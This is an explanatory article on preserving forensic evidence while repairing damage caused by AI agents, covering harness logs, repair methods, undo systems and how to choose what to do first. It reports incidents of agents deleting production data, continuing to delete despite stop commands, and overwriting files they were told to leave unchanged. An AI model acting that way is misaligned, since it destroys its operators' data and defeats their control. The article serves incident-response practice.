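# Preserving evidence while undoing the damage done by AI agents

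## The forensic rule and the records an AI agent leaves

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can act through tools, such as a command line, a database or an email account, with little human direction between steps. When an agent deletes data, or enters or changes a system it should have left alone, the people responsible have to undo the damage and find out why it happened. These two jobs can conflict because many repairs overwrite the traces that an investigation depends on.

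Suppose a company asks an agent to clear out old test records, and the agent deletes a table of live customer orders. The operations team can restore the whole server from last night's copy in twenty minutes. But the agent ran on that server too, and its session file is the only record of the instructions, documents and commands that led to the deletion. The file was created this morning, so last night's copy does not contain it, and restoring the server erases it. Customers can then order again, but nobody can tell whether the agent had the wrong database address in its settings or followed an instruction in a document it had opened.

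Cyber forensics has a standing rule for this situation: preserve the evidence, then repair.

### Where the rule comes from

The usual reference is RFC 3227, *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), published in February 2002 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A working group on security incident processing produced it (IESG, *Protocol Action*, 2001). The guidelines tell system administrators to capture as accurate a picture of the system as they can, change as little as possible while doing it, and leave analysis until collection is over. Administrators should first collect the evidence that will disappear soonest. Forensic examiners call this sequence the order of volatility, and on a conventional computer it runs from processor registers and memory through temporary files and the disk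 to archival media. The guidelines also advise against shutting the machine down before collection is complete, because much of the evidence may be lost and an attacker may have altered the shutdown scripts to destroy more.

The motive was practical, because by 2002 administrators could quickly reinstall an operating system or return a machine to a known state, but little had been done to make archiving evidence easier. Brezinski and Killalea called reversion the "easy option" and archiving the difficult one. The team with the twenty-minute restore faces the same temptation to revert instead of archiving the evidence.

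The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then worked the rule into its advice on handling incidents. In *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (SP 800-86), Kent, Chevalier and colleagues (2006) told analysts to rank each source of data by its likely value, its volatility and the effort of getting it. If nobody yet knows whether the evidence will matter, the default is to preserve it. In 2012 the checklist in NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (SP 800-61, revision 2) placed acquiring and securing evidence before containing the incident, and well before recovering from it. The reason was that an early snapshot, a copy of a system's state at one moment, may do more to identify the problem than most other things a responder can do at that stage. A later snapshot also includes any changes the responders have made by accident.

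None of these authors treated the rule as absolute. Brezinski and Killalea did not want administrators to follow their guidelines rigidly at every incident, and their procedure has the administrator block outside changes to the system before copying anything. Kent and colleagues wanted containment to keep evidence intact "whenever possible", but warned that taking a critical system offline for several hours to copy its disks could cost an organisation a lot of money. In 2012, NIST listed the need for evidence as one criterion for choosing a containment strategy, alongside potential damage, service availability, and the time and resources required. NIST also cautioned that the checklist in that edition did not dictate an exact sequence of steps.

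The current edition, revision 3 of SP 800-61, replaced the 2012 guide in April 2025 and is even less prescriptive. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) ask responders to balance quick recovery against a more thorough investigation, and note that every response strategy has trade-offs. They left out detailed procedures because these now change too often and vary too much for a single static publication. An auditor who faults a team for departing from "NIST's order" is therefore relying on a superseded checklist that itself allowed departures.

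Still, the 2025 edition gives a strong reason to keep the evidence. Nelson and colleagues recommend that responders fix the root causes of an incident before they put restored systems back into production, and a team cannot do that if it has erased the evidence of those causes. It can restore the orders table, restart the agent with the same settings, and lose the table again. The guidance is probably best read as making preservation a strong default that gives way when waiting would let serious harm continue.

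### The phases of a response

Incident responders divide their work into phases, and the conflict between preserving evidence and repairing damage differs in each. Detection is discovering and confirming that something has gone wrong. Containment is stopping the harm from spreading, for example by pausing the agent or revoking its credentials. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, suggests in its guidance on incidents involving language models that an agent's tools be disabled or switched to read-only. It also advises that containment should be reversible and stop ongoing harm first. Pausing an agent can leave its files untouched, but killing the process loses whatever it held only in memory.

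Eradication removes whatever let the incident happen or would let it continue. In a conventional intrusion, responders delete malware, disable breached accounts and close the vulnerabilities the attacker used. For an agent, they might delete a false note from its stored memory or narrow a permission that was far wider than its task needed. In recovery, responders return systems to normal operation by restoring a backup, rebuilding a machine or replacing damaged files, and then check that the systems work. Most of the evidence is at risk during recovery, but eradication can destroy some too. For example, if responders delete the false note without copying it, they lose evidence of a possible cause.

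### How an agent run works

A language model takes in text and produces text. Everything else that makes it an agent happens in the harness, the software around the model that assembles its input, carries out its tool calls and stores its session. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the older word "scaffolding" for much the same thing. The records left after a run therefore depend heavily on what the harness saves.

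The most detailed account of those records is Gruber and Hilgert's *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which examines OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines. Gruber and Hilgert read its source code, installed it on a virtual Linux machine and had it carry out a series of actions. They took an image of the disk after each one and compared successive images to see which files had changed.

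A run starts with a user's message, a scheduled job, or a task from another agent. The harness then assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive at that step. This includes the system prompt (the standing instructions on the agent's role and limits), the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools, and any stored notes or retrieved documents. OpenClaw builds its system prompt from a handful of text files in the agent's workspace. Those files remain on the disk but may have changed since the incident. OpenClaw sometimes also saves a summary of which files went into the prompt and how many characters each contributed, though Gruber and Hilgert found that this summary did not persist reliably. OpenClaw does not store the assembled context.

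The model's response may include reasoning text, which a model writes while working towards an answer or an action. The harness can save only what the provider, the company that supplies the model, sends back. For current Claude and Gemini models, that is a summary, plus encrypted data that an investigator cannot read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash comprehensive and useful, but they also cite research in which reasoning models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. Reasoning text can therefore suggest where to look for a cause, but it is weak proof of one.

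A tool call is a request to run a command, query or service with particular arguments. If the model's response contains one, the harness carries it out. OpenClaw writes the request and its result to the session transcript as two entries with a shared identifier. The result entry has a timestamp and an error flag, and for shell commands it may also include the running time and exit code. For the lost orders table, the request entry would contain the deletion command with its exact arguments. The harness adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the model answers without requesting another tool.

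Some tool calls write to the agent's memory, the notes it stores and reads back in later steps or sessions. OpenClaw keeps a dated file for each day and instructs the agent to read the two most recent ones when a session starts. So a mistaken note from Tuesday can affect a command on Wednesday, and Wednesday's transcript may show the note without showing where it came from. The transcript includes the content of the agent's own writes and edits, so an investigator can often rebuild an earlier version of a file, unless a person has edited it by hand.

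When a conversation grows too large, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a step known as compaction, and OpenClaw marks the place in the transcript. From then on the model works from the summary, so an instruction such as "never touch the production database" could be missing from the model's input but still appear earlier in the transcript.

A trajectory is the ordered record of a run, including its inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results. OpenClaw's transcripts come close to this and are fairly durable, because when a user deletes a session, the software renames the file and leaves it on the disk. The runtime logs, one of the few places that list which tools the model had available in a given run, are much more fragile. OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours each time its logger starts, so restarting the agent two days after an incident can erase them.

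Other harnesses may save far less. Gruber and Hilgert compared their results with an earlier forensic study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building multi-agent systems. The investigators in that study recovered neither reasoning text nor structured records of tool calls. AutoGen's developers had retired its runtime logging, and the investigators had not treated reasoning text as a kind of evidence to look for. The OpenClaw findings cover only one version on one operating system, and only what was on the disk, not main memory or network traffic.

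### Records of the agent and traces in the damaged system

An agent's run can change things outside the agent, for example by deleting a table, creating a user account or sending an email. Like any other action, these changes leave traces in the damaged system's database logs, file timestamps and access records, which investigators can read with conventional forensic methods. The agent's own transcript, memory, settings and logs are separate records, and an investigation normally needs both sets.

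A database log can show which account dropped the orders table at 10:42. If the agent was using an employee's credentials, the log may not show whether the employee or the agent did it. The agent's transcript contains the command and the text that preceded it, but confirming what the command did requires checking the database. Comparing sources also exposes gaps. Gruber and Hilgert note that a tool call that appears in OpenClaw's runtime logs but not in the transcript can point to tampering.

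Different organisations often hold different pieces of the evidence. The deployer, which runs the agent in its own work, can in principle see every input the agent receives, but Chan and colleagues point out that it may choose not to store them out of respect for users' privacy. The operator of an outside service sees only the requests that reach it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) groups the information that helps to identify a cause into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools, and one party rarely has all of it. In the opening example, by contrast, the agent's records and the damaged database were on the same disk, so a single restore would wipe out both kinds of evidence.

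### Incidents without an attacker

Brezinski and Killalea wrote to help administrators catch an intruder and get the evidence admitted in court. Every example of an incident in the 2025 NIST guidance also involves an attacker. The guidance's definition of an incident covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", as well as breaches of security or acceptable-use policy. If an agent deletes a table with credentials its own company issued, the deletion doesn't clearly fit the first part of that definition. It fits the second part if it broke a policy, which may not be clear until someone has investigated.

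*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) advises investigators to keep open the possibility that a model worked as intended and produced a harmful result without any attack. Its running example is an assistant at a financial firm that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be corrupted training data, a planted instruction, a bad entry in the document store, a routine model update or a weak check on the transaction tool, and several of these look alike from the outside.

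When an AI agent causes damage without an attacker, there is nobody to prosecute, but the evidence is still worth keeping because the cause probably lies in instructions, settings or permissions that the company will use again the next day. Nelson and colleagues suggest weighing the possibility of prosecution when deciding what to retain. They observe that teams might not follow formal chain-of-custody procedures, which document who held each piece of evidence and how, for every incident, since most malware cases never reach a prosecutor. A team that applied only the prosecution test to an accident with its own agent might keep nothing. Even in 2012, however, NIST gave resolving the incident as the primary reason for gathering evidence, and Kent and colleagues counted troubleshooting and recovery from accidental damage among the uses of forensics.

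Precautions against an intruder are still sensible, because responders cannot know at the outset whether someone planted an instruction, and an agent with command-line access may have been able to alter its own records.

### Causes that exist only as text

A conventional intrusion tends to leave its cause on the machine, as a malicious file or an unpatched flaw, whereas an AI agent may delete a table because of one sentence in its input. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre describes AI incidents as often "text-driven", triggered by prompts, documents, web pages or support tickets. A web page may change by the next day, so investigators need the copy that was in the model's context. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the assembled context among the most volatile evidence an AI system has, because it is usually lost when the request ends unless someone logs or intercepts it on its way to the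 model.

Asking the agent to do the task again will not reliably reproduce the cause either. In Gruber and Hilgert's tests, the same request for a reminder sometimes led OpenClaw to create a scheduled job and sometimes to edit a file of periodic tasks. The model's output varies from run to run even on identical input, and changes to memory files and outside services alter the input.

The forensic rule "most volatile first" works only if the volatile evidence still exists when the responder arrives. In the example, nobody had logged the agent's context, and it was gone before anyone noticed the missing table. Such evidence has to be preserved while the agent is running normally. Kent and colleagues gave similar advice in 2006, when they recommended that organisations routinely forward copies of their logs to secure central servers. If the company had done this with its agent's sessions, the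 team could have restored the server at once and still had the session file to read.

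## What each way of undoing the damage erases

Restoring a system replaces its damaged state with another, so it erases whatever existed only in the damaged state. In the orders example, forwarding the agent's session file to another server would not have preserved the damaged database. The amount lost depends on the method, and most methods have a variant that makes the same repair but loses less.

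| Way of undoing the damage | What it erases | What survives | Variant that loses less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a database in place | The damaged tables, changes since the backup, and any transaction log not yet archived | Archived log, logs on other machines | Copy the data directory first |
| Recovering a database in place to a point in time | The damaged state, and often the newest stretch of log | Archived log, until its retention period ends | Recover into a new instance |
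| Restoring into a new instance | Nothing at first; everything if someone later deletes the old instance | The whole damaged database | Stop the old instance and set a date before which nobody may delete it |
| Resetting a container | Files outside mounted volumes, memory, usually the container's local log | Volumes, forwarded logs, the original image | Pause it, export its files, start a replacement |
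| Reimaging a machine | The agent's sessions, memory, settings and logs; remnants of deleted files | Records held by the model provider and outside services | Fit a new disk, or copy the old one first |
| `git reset --hard` | Uncommitted edits to tracked files; the branch's link to the agent's commits | The commits themselves, for some weeks, on that machine | Label the damaged commit with a new branch first |
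| `git revert` | No committed work | The agent's commit and its reversal | Save uncommitted edits separately |
| Deleting a session or agent memory | The instruction or note that may have caused the action, and its link to a source | Sometimes a renamed file or a search index | Move it out of the agent's reach |
| Rotating credentials | The chance to test what the old key could reach; sometimes its usage record | Access logs that list the key's identifier | Deactivate the key, delete it later |
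| Redeploying with a new prompt or model | The configuration that produced the action | Whatever the team stored by version | Deploy beside the old version and keep both |

### Databases

A database server writes each change to a transaction log before the change reaches the tables on disk, so that it can recover after a crash. In point-in-time recovery, the administrator loads an older backup, and the server replays the changes in this log up to a chosen moment, say 10:41, a minute before the agent dropped the orders table. The recovery leaves out the log from 10:42 onwards, which is the part an investigator most wants.

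Database products treat that part differently. PostgreSQL, an open-source database, starts a new branch of log history after the recovery without overwriting the archived files of the old branch. But the newest files may not have reached the archive, and they sit in the data directory that the administrator is about to overwrite. Microsoft calls this unarchived remainder the "tail of the log" in SQL Server, and an administrator who overwrites the database without backing up the tail loses it.

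The transaction log is also incomplete evidence. In PostgreSQL, it records changes to data but not the text of the command or the account that issued it. PostgreSQL records those in a separate message log if someone has configured it to. Its built-in log collector also stores that log in the data directory by default, so emptying the directory for a restore can delete both logs.

Restoring into a new instance avoids nearly all of this, and some managed services, including Amazon's RDS, offer point-in-time recovery only this way. The team points its application at the new server and keeps the old one for the investigators. It should stop the old server, because when an agent deletes rows from a PostgreSQL table without dropping the table, the rows stay in the file until a background process removes them, and that process runs only while the server is running.

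A restore can also erase legitimate work done after the agent's mistake. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had an agent's tool edit a file, then made a second edit on behalf of someone else. Restoring the saved copy of the file erased the second edit every time. A three-way merge, which compares both versions with the saved original, removed only the agent's edit if the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged if they were on the same line. In a similar test with SQLite, a small database engine, dropping a table the agent had created also destroyed a row that someone had since added. The database then matched its original state, so a check that compared only the before and after states would have missed the lost row.

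### Containers and machines

A container runs a program in isolation, with a file system made of a read-only image and a thin writable layer on top. Unless the operator has mounted a separate storage volume, everything the agent saves goes into the writable layer. Removing the container deletes that layer and, with Docker's default settings, the container's output log. Restarting a container in Docker keeps its files and clears only its memory, whereas Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, normally builds a new container from the image. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, container resets removed parts of the transcripts.

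Reimaging a machine overwrites its disk with a clean operating system. It suits a machine that nobody trusts any longer, but it also erases the agent's records, which tend to be on that disk. Gruber and Hilgert found nearly all of OpenClaw's data in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. The folder includes older copies of the settings file, which an investigator can use to work out roughly which settings applied on a given day. The runtime logs are in the system's temporary directory, which many Linux systems empty at every reboot, so the logs may be lost before the reimaging starts.

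### Code, memory, credentials and prompts

In Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, a branch is a label on a chain of commits. `git reset` moves the label back to an earlier commit, and with the `--hard` option it also overwrites the working files. The agent's commits remain on that machine, listed in a local journal called the reflog. By default, these entries expire after 30 days, and Git may then delete the commits. Pushing or cloning does not copy the reflog, so if the agent worked in a container that no longer exists, the reflog is gone too.

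`git revert` instead adds a new commit containing the opposite changes, and the agent's commit stays in the history with its author, time and message. It is also harder to undo the wrong commit by mistake this way. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a colleague had committed on top of the agent's work, and resetting the branch by one step removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. If the agent committed a password, reverting leaves it in the history, so the team has to rewrite the history. The team should first save a copy of the original repository somewhere with restricted access.

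Deleting too little of an agent's memory is as much a risk as deleting too much. OpenClaw keeps a searchable index of its notes in a database that includes their text, so a false note may survive there after a responder deletes it from the notes folder. The surviving copy is useful to an investigator, but the agent might also find it again. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a less visible leftover, the working state that a model server keeps between requests. In research it cites, state left from an abandoned branch of a conversation changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request.

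Shah and Kathrotia also want a harness to keep the relevant parts of a session for as long as any memory derived from them exists, because otherwise nobody can trace a note to its source. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a memory store in which each write creates a new snapshot of the whole memory and a rollback selects an earlier one. If the store keeps the later snapshots, a responder can take the false note out of use and still examine it.

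Replacing keys and passwords (rotating credentials) is usually urgent and does little harm to the damaged data. But once the old key stops working, nobody can use it to check what the agent could have reached, and on some services deleting a key also deletes the record of its last use. Deactivating the key instead of deleting it stops the harm equally well. The responder should note the key's identifier and permissions before changing anything, because OpenClaw, for example, stores its keys in settings files, where the new keys will overwrite the old ones.

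Restoring the agent can undo some of this work. *ACRFence* (2026) describes single-use authorisation tokens that reappear when someone returns an agent to an earlier checkpoint, where it has no memory of using them. In its example, a manager approves the deletion of Alice's data, and the restored agent uses the same approval to delete Bob's. An investigator would notice only by comparing the approval log with the execution log.

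Redeployment can erase the evidence of why an agent acted, though it looks like the most harmless of these repairs because it is ordinary maintenance. *Agent Incident Forensics*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, describes a hypothetical customer who asks about a refund that an agent issued six days earlier. Since then, the team has edited the prompt four times, changed the model and rebuilt the document index, and the harness has trimmed the conversation. The logs record the refund, but nobody can reconstruct why the agent issued it. The post recommends storing each prompt under a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its content, because a colleague can reuse a label like "v3.1" for a different text.

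### Reversing an effect with a new action

A compensating action is a new action that reverses the effect of an earlier one, which stays on the record. Bookkeepers similarly correct a wrong entry by adding an opposite one. In computing, the idea goes back to sagas, a 1987 proposal for database jobs too long to run as a single transaction. A saga splits the job into smaller steps and pairs each with an operation that undoes it (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*). If an agent has booked a flight and a hotel but cannot get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

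To recover the lost orders, the team could load last night's backup into a separate database and copy only the missing table back into the live one. This is much better for an investigation than a rollback, because everything else in the live database would stay current and its log would show both the deletion and the repair.

Compensation is a further change to the system under investigation, so it can alter modification times and set off automatic processes. The responder should therefore copy the affected rows first. Compensation may also leave a residue. When Waghmare and Sufi created a SQLite table with automatic numbering and then dropped it, an empty internal table remained. They got better results from conditional updates, which reverse a change only if the row still has the value the agent wrote. When someone had changed the row since, the update did nothing and the newer value remained.

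A more serious difficulty is that the responder has to know whether the original action happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of runs, one normal and one in which a remote service carried out the agent's request but the confirmation never arrived. Across 2,880 pairs, the agents completed 83.54% of the normal runs. In the pairs where they completed the normal run, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.72% of the time. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the effect, for example by charging a customer twice, in 53.33% of trials. The main study used two small open models, but commercial models showed the same gap.

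Keeping a journal of requests on the agent's side raised recovery only slightly, from 42.77% with plain retrying to 43.89%, because the journal could not show whether the remote service had acted. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) argues more generally that storing a request locally cannot make up for a record the outside service does not keep. Likewise, an unconfirmed request in an agent's transcript is evidence only that the agent attempted the action.

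### Systems built to undo an agent's work

Researchers have built several systems that can automatically reverse an agent's actions. All of them keep some record of what to undo, but in most cases that record is only partly useful as evidence.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents an early design for undoing agents' actions, without benchmark results. It argues that people find it easier to judge the outcome of an action than to approve the code beforehand, provided they can undo the action. For databases, either a model writes a reverse command, which GoEx tries out on a stripped-down copy, or GoEx holds the transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back. The reverse command adds a second operation alongside the first, whereas the rollback leaves the tables as if nothing had happened. GoEx undoes a message sent on Slack, the workplace chat service, by deleting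 it, which also deletes evidence.

STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a team of agents to repair faults in cloud systems. Before each attempted repair, which can include at most 20 commands, it records the state of the system. It then puts each change on a stack, along with the state to return to. If the system gets worse, judged by alerts, breaches of service targets and unhealthy machines, an undo agent reverses the changes on the stack, starting with the latest. STRATUS refuses commands it cannot reverse, and it moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them.

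STRATUS, using GPT-4o, solved 9 of 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark. It solved 3 when it could retry but not undo, and 2 when it had a single attempt. On a second benchmark, ITBench, it solved 9 of 18, but in eight problems it relied on the injected fault disappearing when the affected component restarted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work on real faults.

The stack is poor evidence because the undo agent removes entries as it works through them. An aborted repair, by design, leaves "no trace" in the sequence of states that the other agents see. Moving files to a backup volume does preserve evidence, as a side effect. Anyone running such a system would need a separate log of every attempt, including the ones it undid.

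RAC, the 2026 system by Perera and colleagues, comes closer. It writes each tool call to a persistent transaction log before running it, then adds the result. After a failure, it works backwards through the log and runs the matching compensations. It marks those entries as compensated instead of deleting them, so the log shows both what the agent did and how the system responded. In tests on three problems with failures that the instructions had not mentioned, each run three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in 8 of 9 runs. SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans its compensations in advance, succeeded in 4. The hardest problem required cancelling two bookings after a third had failed. RAC succeeded in two of three runs on that problem with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in none of three with GPT-5.4.

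If RAC finds no compensating tool for an action, it treats the action as having had no side effects. An investigator therefore cannot conclude from a missing compensation entry in RAC's log that there was nothing to undo. The log also covers tool calls but not the full text in the model's context.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also rewinds the agent's own context. It saves the context and the workspace files at each step, and lets the agent choose an earlier point to return to. On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. A rewind replaces the failed branch in the agent's context with a summary the agent wrote. This helps the agent try something else, but an investigator would want the branch itself, since the summary contains only what the agent considered useful.

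One of their cases shows that a repair can succeed without recovering the evidence. An agent without the rewind function had orders to leave six deliberately broken test files unchanged, but it overwrote them by running a script with the wrong setting. It later made new broken files, which the software correctly rejected, but their contents did not match the originals.

Restoring an agent can also add misleading records. In the *ACRFence* experiments, returning an agent to a checkpoint led to duplicate transactions in all 10 trials, compared with none in 10 trials without a restore. Each duplicate had its own reference number and looked legitimate by itself. Shah and Kathrotia start with preserving evidence. Their harness records everything that passes between context, memory, tools and storage, and they propose using the same records for recovery. In 240 test runs with deliberately introduced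 faults, the records could be used to locate causes and find violations that logs of tool calls alone had missed. Recording evidence first and basing recovery on it seems more promising, although few systems can yet undo anything at all. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability in the research it covers.

### Whether snapshots and append-only storage remove the conflict

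Two storage techniques might seem to allow repair without losing evidence. A copy-on-write file system writes changed data to a new place and leaves the old data where it was. A snapshot then only has to mark the old data as still needed, which takes seconds even on a large disk. Append-only storage accepts new records but does not let anyone alter or remove existing ones.

The claim is largely right for data that an organisation controls. The team with the twenty-minute restore could snapshot the damaged server, restore it, and examine the snapshot afterwards, so it would hardly need to decide whether to restore or investigate first.

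On ZFS, a file system, rolling back to last night's snapshot requires destroying every later one, including any that a responder took of the damage this morning. Cloning the old snapshot instead keeps the later ones. Disk snapshots also omit the contents of memory and any file that the agent created and deleted between snapshots.

An append-only log helps only if it is outside the system the team restores. Shah and Kathrotia put the audit log in a separate store that the agent cannot modify, partly because a rollback cuts off the session history. Linking log entries by hashes makes a missing entry detectable, but not if the whole store is rolled back to an earlier state. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that a compromised store could roll back both its data and its local log, and recommends recording the latest position with an independent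 system.

The claim is much weaker outside the organisation's own systems. A snapshot can preserve the company's copy of an email, but it cannot recall the email or show who read it. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) classes leaks, irreversible transfers and physical effects as harm beyond credible recovery. Irreversible actions may be common. Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 tools that agents can call. Of these, 203 change something, and the researchers labelled 115 of those irreversible. The labels are drafts, and when one of the two researchers reviewed a sample of 148 with AI help, he agreed with only 75. Of his 73 changes, 67 moved a tool into a class that is harder to undo.

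Neither technique can preserve what nobody recorded, such as a context the harness never saved. *Revisable by Design* (2026) observes that an agent's context, unlike the outside world, can always be rolled back, because it is only data that the software can truncate. This is a drawback for an investigator, because rolling back the context can erase evidence.

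## Deciding whether to copy evidence or restore first

A team rarely has to choose between preserving evidence and repairing the damage if it can snapshot the damaged system in seconds or restore into a new instance. The choice arises when copying is slow or the team can only restore over the damaged system. Before choosing, the team needs to know whether the harm is still growing, whether anyone can stop it without erasing anything, how long a copy would take, and who would be harmed in the meantime.

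### Whether harm is still growing

An agent can finish doing damage before anyone notices. In April 2026, one deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, in about nine seconds. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a case from September in which a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Someone watching the screen might have stopped the second deletion halfway, but no human could have reacted in time at PocketOS.

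AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), an unofficial playbook not yet tested in a real incident, suggests watching an active agent for 60 seconds before stopping it, if that is safe, because its actions are evidence. At the rate in Fadilpašić's case, roughly 28,000 files would be lost in that minute. The advice may suit an agent that is posting harmless nonsense, but not one that is deleting or sending data.

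Harm can also grow after the agent has stopped. Deleted-items folders empty automatically, grace periods for undoing a deletion run out, and payments clear. The agent may have left scheduled jobs, sub-agents or new accounts behind, so the incident may not be over even if the agent's process has ended.

### Stopping the agent without erasing its state

AI Investigations ranks the ways of stopping an agent by severity and recommends the mildest one that works. Responders should first revoke the agent's credentials at the services it acts on, such as email, cloud accounts and payment systems. The agent keeps running with its memory intact, but its requests to those services fail. If that is not enough, responders should cut its network connection, then suspend the process, and kill it only as a last resort.

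Measures narrower than disabling the whole system can be enough. Agent Axiom's *Incident Response Playbook for Agent Systems*, also unofficial, recommends disabling a single capability, requiring human approval for risky actions, or pausing writes to memory. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a vendor's blog post, also recommends making the agent's document store read-only, which prevents further changes while letting investigators read the contents.

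Responders should distinguish the credentials the agent uses to act from the key the harness uses to reach the model. Revoking the model key can make the harness exit with an error and lose whatever it held in memory, and may also lock the team out of the provider's records. Aona AI's *AI Incident Response Playbook* advises exporting the prompt and response logs before revoking access, if possible.

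On Linux, `kill -STOP` suspends a process and preserves its memory, which would be lost if the process were killed. That memory may include the context assembled for the latest step, transcript entries the harness has not yet saved, and tool calls waiting to run. Harnesses like OpenClaw do not store the assembled context, so a copy of the process's memory may be the only way to recover it.

Pausing has limits that matter in practice:

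- `kill -STOP` freezes only the process it names. If the agent has launched a separate deletion command, that command keeps running, so it is safer to pause the whole container or virtual machine.
- A pause does not recall requests that have already reached an outside service.
- A paused process may hold locks on a database and block other users.
- Kubernetes may restart a frozen container that fails its health checks, so the team should switch off automatic restarts first.

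Responders should also pause a container instead of replacing it, because the host may not be able to recover the old files. In the support thread *Data loss due to unexpected redeployments during infrastructure incident (May 20)*, a customer of the hosting company Railway reported losing about a month of application data this way.

Asking an agent to stop does not reliably contain it. AI Investigations cites an incident in which an OpenClaw agent kept deleting despite repeated stop commands until its operator killed the process at the machine. Killing the process lost the contents of memory but stopped the deletion, which was the right choice if the operator had no less drastic way to stop it.

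### How long a copy takes and who waits for it

Whether to copy evidence before restoring depends on what the team needs to copy. Copying a session folder of a few hundred megabytes takes seconds or minutes. Reading a 500-gigabyte disk at 200 megabytes a second takes about 42 minutes, but a snapshot of the same disk may take seconds. The team should therefore estimate the time for each item separately, starting with the small files that the restore would overwrite.

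Copying evidence delays recovery only if it makes users wait longer. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to find and check the right backup, a colleague can copy the agent's files in that time without delaying the restore. Copying also adds no delay whenever the agent's records and the damaged system are on different machines.

Delaying a restore to copy evidence often affects people who have no say in the decision. When PocketOS lost its database, its customers had renters arriving to collect cars and no record of who the renters were. A software company that counted only its own lost revenue would have badly underestimated the harm from an hour's delay.

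### Restore first or preserve first

Reliability engineers usually argue for restoring service first, because an outage is already doing harm and an investigation will help only later, if at all. Responders can't tell in the first minutes which files will matter, and preserving everything can keep a service down for hours. They may also be able to make a repeat much less likely without knowing the cause, for example by removing the agent's permission to delete.

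Forensic investigators reply that erased evidence may be lost for good, while an outage is temporary. They add that rerunning an agent's task may not reproduce the failure. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives this as a reason to keep a model's raw output. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly argues that traditional response frameworks assume deterministic behaviour and evidence in familiar places such as disk images. Roval AI's *When an AI agent causes harm* calls repairing before preserving the most common mistake in agent incidents, though this is a commercial blog's judgement and not a measured result.

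Those who would copy evidence first and those who would restore first both want to stop continuing harm at once, and neither side has much reason to oppose a two-minute copy of the session files or a restore into a separate instance. They disagree only about slow copies made while users wait, where the right choice depends on the amounts involved.

### When repair should come first regardless

If an agent's actions put people in physical danger, responders should make them safe, no matter what evidence is lost. AI Investigations allows no exceptions to this rule. It applies when an agent has changed the settings of a medical device or an industrial controller, and it may also apply when an agent is sending messages to vulnerable people.

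The choice is nearly as clear when data is still leaking. Usually the team can stop the leak by revoking a key or blocking outgoing traffic, which destroys little evidence. If shutting down the server is the only quick way to stop it, the team should do that. Someone can photograph the screen and note the time, but the team should not delay the shutdown to copy the server's memory.

Repair also comes first when it will soon become impossible. If a deleted mailbox can be recovered only within the next ten minutes, the team should recover it before copying the agent's files. Recovering the mailbox may also preserve evidence, because its contents show what the agent deleted.

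### A cost test for the remaining cases

For everything else, a rough calculation helps. Suppose the team restores at once and never finds the cause. The incident may then happen again. Copying first prolongs the outage but improves the chance of finding the cause and preventing a repeat. It is worthwhile when

c × t < Δp × r × L

Here c is the cost of delay per hour and t is the delay in hours. Δp is the gain in the chance of finding the cause, r is the chance that the incident recurs if nobody finds the cause, and L is the loss if it recurs.

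As a hypothetical example, if Δp is 0.4, r is 0.25 and L is $60,000, the right-hand side is $6,000. A delay of up to 90 minutes is then worth it if the outage costs $4,000 an hour, but only up to 9 minutes if it costs $40,000 an hour.

The test works best on one item at a time. Suppose each hour of delay costs $4,000 and finding the cause is worth $15,000. Copying the session folder takes two minutes and raises the chance of finding the cause by 0.3, so it costs about $133 for an expected benefit of $4,500. A full disk image would then take another three hours and add only 0.05, so it would cost $12,000 for an expected benefit of $750. The team should copy the folder, skip the image and restore.

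The estimate of r deserves the most thought. An agent that runs the same job hundreds of times a day may be almost certain to repeat the failure. If r is 1, the benefit in the first example rises to $24,000, enough to justify six hours of delay at $4,000 an hour. If the company retires the agent, r falls close to zero and there is no reason to wait under this test. Removing a dangerous permission also lowers r, which is why the reliability engineers' argument is strongest when a simple block is available.

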